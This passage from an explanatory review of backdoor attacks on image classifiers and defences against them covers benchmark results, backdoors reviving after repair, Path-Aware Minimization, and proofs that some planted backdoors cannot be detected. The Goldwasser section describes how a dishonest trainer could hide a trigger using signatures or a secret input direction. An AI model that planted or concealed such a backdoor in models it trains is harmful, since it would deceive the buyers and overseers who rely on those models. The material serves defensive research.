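Wu and colleagues examined one clean-label attack to find out why. Before fine-tuning, the backdoored network classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 92% at a 10% rate. Fine-tuning changes weights in proportion to the network's errors, so it hardly changed the network poisoned at 5%, and the backdoor survived. The network poisoned at 10% made more errors, and correcting them also disturbed the backdoor.

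Tests that use only a 10% poisoning rate, as many do, may therefore overstate how well defences based on fine-tuning work, and a careful attacker would use less poison anyway. The finding also suggests that the source of the trusted set matters. Fine-tuning a network on images it has already memorised changes it little, so a buyer's own photographs might work better, though Wu and colleagues didn't test that.

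### Larger datasets and repeated runs

The enlarged edition, *BackdoorBench* by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), covers 12 attacks and 16 defences in 11,492 tests. It scores each defence with a single number, the defence effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ the fall in clean accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is poor. ANP's averages in the table above would give about 0.79. Like the utility measure in *Fine-Pruning*, this formula values a point of accuracy and a point of attack success equally.

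Most defences scored well on the three datasets of small images but much worse on Tiny ImageNet. The patch attack was the easiest to remove, while the 2017 blended attack resisted most defences on all four datasets. Wu and colleagues also found that ANP and CLP depend heavily on their pruning cut-offs, which a defender has to choose without seeing the attack success rate.

In a newer benchmark from 2025, Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences at their default settings against five attacks on four networks, including a vision transformer. The benchmark used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet, and included only a few of the methods covered here, among them Spectral Signatures and Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after applying Spectral Signatures was 41% at a 0.5% poisoning rate, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. Abad and colleagues conclude that Spectral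 Signatures often preserves accuracy but doesn't stop the attack.

Meta-Sift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of a poisoned dataset, was the only defence that both stopped the attacks on ImageNet and kept the model accurate. It held attack success at 1% or less, with accuracy between 66% and 80%. With the same settings, it reduced CIFAR-100 classifiers to about 12% accuracy, so success on a hard dataset doesn't guarantee success on an easier one.

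Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably make several defences look worse than they could be. That caveat applies less to their repeated runs. They ran one patch attack ten times on the same network and dataset, and for more than half of the defences, attack success varied widely between runs while clean accuracy stayed steady. Many papers report only a single run, which can therefore rank two defences wrongly. Defenders also can't judge from steady clean accuracy whether a particular repair worked.

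Only about 5% of the reviewed papers report running time, and three of the tested defences failed to finish within ten hours in some settings.

### Whether a repair lasts

All of these results come from models tested immediately after repair. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied what happens later by repairing image classifiers with five methods, including ANP, and then training them briefly on data that included a few poisoned images.

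ANP and a fine-tuning method called FST both seemed to remove the backdoors, but extra training with a few poisoned images quickly brought them back. Attack success recovered to an average of about 82% after ANP and 85% after FST. Clean networks given the same training did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired networks must have kept part of the backdoor they had learned earlier.

Min and colleagues also found that further small changes to triggered images could reactivate the backdoors without changing the weights. On CIFAR-10, these image changes raised attack success by 66 points on average but had little effect on clean networks.

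One repair did last, in which Min and colleagues fine-tuned the network on images with the real trigger and correct labels. Average attack success on CIFAR-10 was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the extra training. A defender can't normally do this because it requires the trigger, but the result shows that a lasting repair is possible.

To understand the difference, they mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

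$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1.$$

Setting $t = 1$ gives the repaired network, and lowering $t$ mixes in more of the backdoored one. With the ordinary repairs, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mix. With the exact repair, it stayed at about 2% or less until the backdoored network made up more than 80%. The ordinary methods stop as soon as the trigger fails, which leaves the repaired network close to one in which the trigger still works.

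Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), keeps pushing after that point. It first uses trigger inversion to make substitute triggered images, then fine-tunes on these and on clean images, all with correct labels. At each step it:

1. Moves the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored network, to $W + \rho\,\dfrac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|}$.
2. Computes the gradient of the error there, where the backdoor is stronger.
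3. Applies that gradient to the original weights $W$.

The network therefore keeps learning to resist the trigger even when its current weights already resist it. The table gives average attack success rates at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Dataset and network | No repair | After PAM | After PAM and extra training | After exact repair and extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.1% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
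| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.3% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 98.6% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% |

The paper's Tiny ImageNet results contradict its statement that the average stays below 4.5% on all three datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, one attack recovered to 14.3%, and PAM lowered accuracy by almost five points, compared with about two on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

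Min and colleagues also used a different $\rho$ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack. They suggest raising $\rho$ as long as accuracy stays acceptable, and report that the results change little above 0.3. PAM also has the limits of trigger inversion. If the search finds nothing like the real trigger, the network has nothing useful to learn from.

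Of the pruning methods compared here, Min and colleagues tested only ANP, so it isn't known how well RNP or LMR would hold up. Until someone tests them, a buyer who repairs a model and later fine-tunes it should treat the new data as possibly poisoned. The trusted set needs the same caution, because a few triggered images with the attacker's label could undo a repair while the defender is still carrying it out.

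### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

Better engineering could fix many of these problems, but it can't remove the limits described by two theoretical results. First, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

For example, suppose a town puts yellow stickers on some of its speed-limit signs, and a company trains a classifier on photographs taken there. The network learns to associate yellow stickers with speed-limit signs. If the town used no stickers but an attacker edited them into the photographs, the training set could be identical.

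Any test that uses only the training set, or a network trained on it, must flag the stickers with the same probability $p$ in both cases. It therefore raises a false alarm in the first case with probability $p$ and misses the attack in the second with probability $1-p$. These error rates add up to 1, so the test is no better than guessing without the data.

This rules out a universal detector, but detectors that use outside information, such as a trusted set, can still work. If the company's own staff photograph the town's signs and find no stickers, the two cases are no longer identical. For the same reason, a trusted set from the wrong source can be worse than none.

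Other methods require an assumption about the attack, such as latent separability. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example that contains it changes the model's predictions on other examples that contain it. If the assumption holds, their detection method has a theoretical guarantee. An attacker can try to break the assumption with a weaker trigger, but may then need more poisoned samples for the attack to work.

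The argument also concerns identifying an attack, not finding what a network relies on. ABS could find the antler shortcut in clean networks without information about whether anyone had planted it. A company that wants its classifier to ignore stickers and antlers may not need to know where those shortcuts came from.

### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

Second, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can build backdoors that no efficient test will find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

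Their first construction works for any classifier. It adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The network behaves normally unless a valid signature is hidden in the fine details of the input. Someone who can only query the network would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. Even seeing triggered inputs wouldn't help them make new ones. An inspector with white-box access might notice the added checking circuit, so this construction doesn't defeat the methods that read weights.

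The second construction does, for a simpler type of model. A random Fourier feature network computes features of the form

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big),$$

where the trainer draws $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the weights that combine the features into a yes-or-no answer. A dishonest trainer picks a secret direction $s$ and chooses each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle:

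$$\phi_i(x + s) \approx -\phi_i(x).$$

Every feature changes sign, and so does the answer. Anyone who doesn't know $s$ would have to solve the continuous learning with errors problem, which has no known efficient algorithm, to distinguish the $g_i$ from ordinary random vectors. This guarantee holds even if the defender has all the weights and the training data. The trainer departs from the training procedure only in the choice of random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, based on a different hard problem.

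The white-box proofs cover only networks whose hidden layer is random and fixed, and they don't show that a deep network trained in the usual way can hide a backdoor equally well. They also require an attacker who controls the training or its random numbers. An attacker who can only add stickered photographs to a dataset doesn't have that control, so the proofs don't affect the defences for trainers.

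The result means that a clean scan can't always prove to a buyer that a model has no backdoor. The buyer may still be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. A buyer with the training data could retrain the model with new random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest having the trainer prove that it chose the random numbers fairly, or averaging the network's answers over noisy copies of each input, which can disable triggers that make only small changes to the input. Fine-tuning is less certain to work, because they show how to build networks whose outputs don't change under gradient descent.
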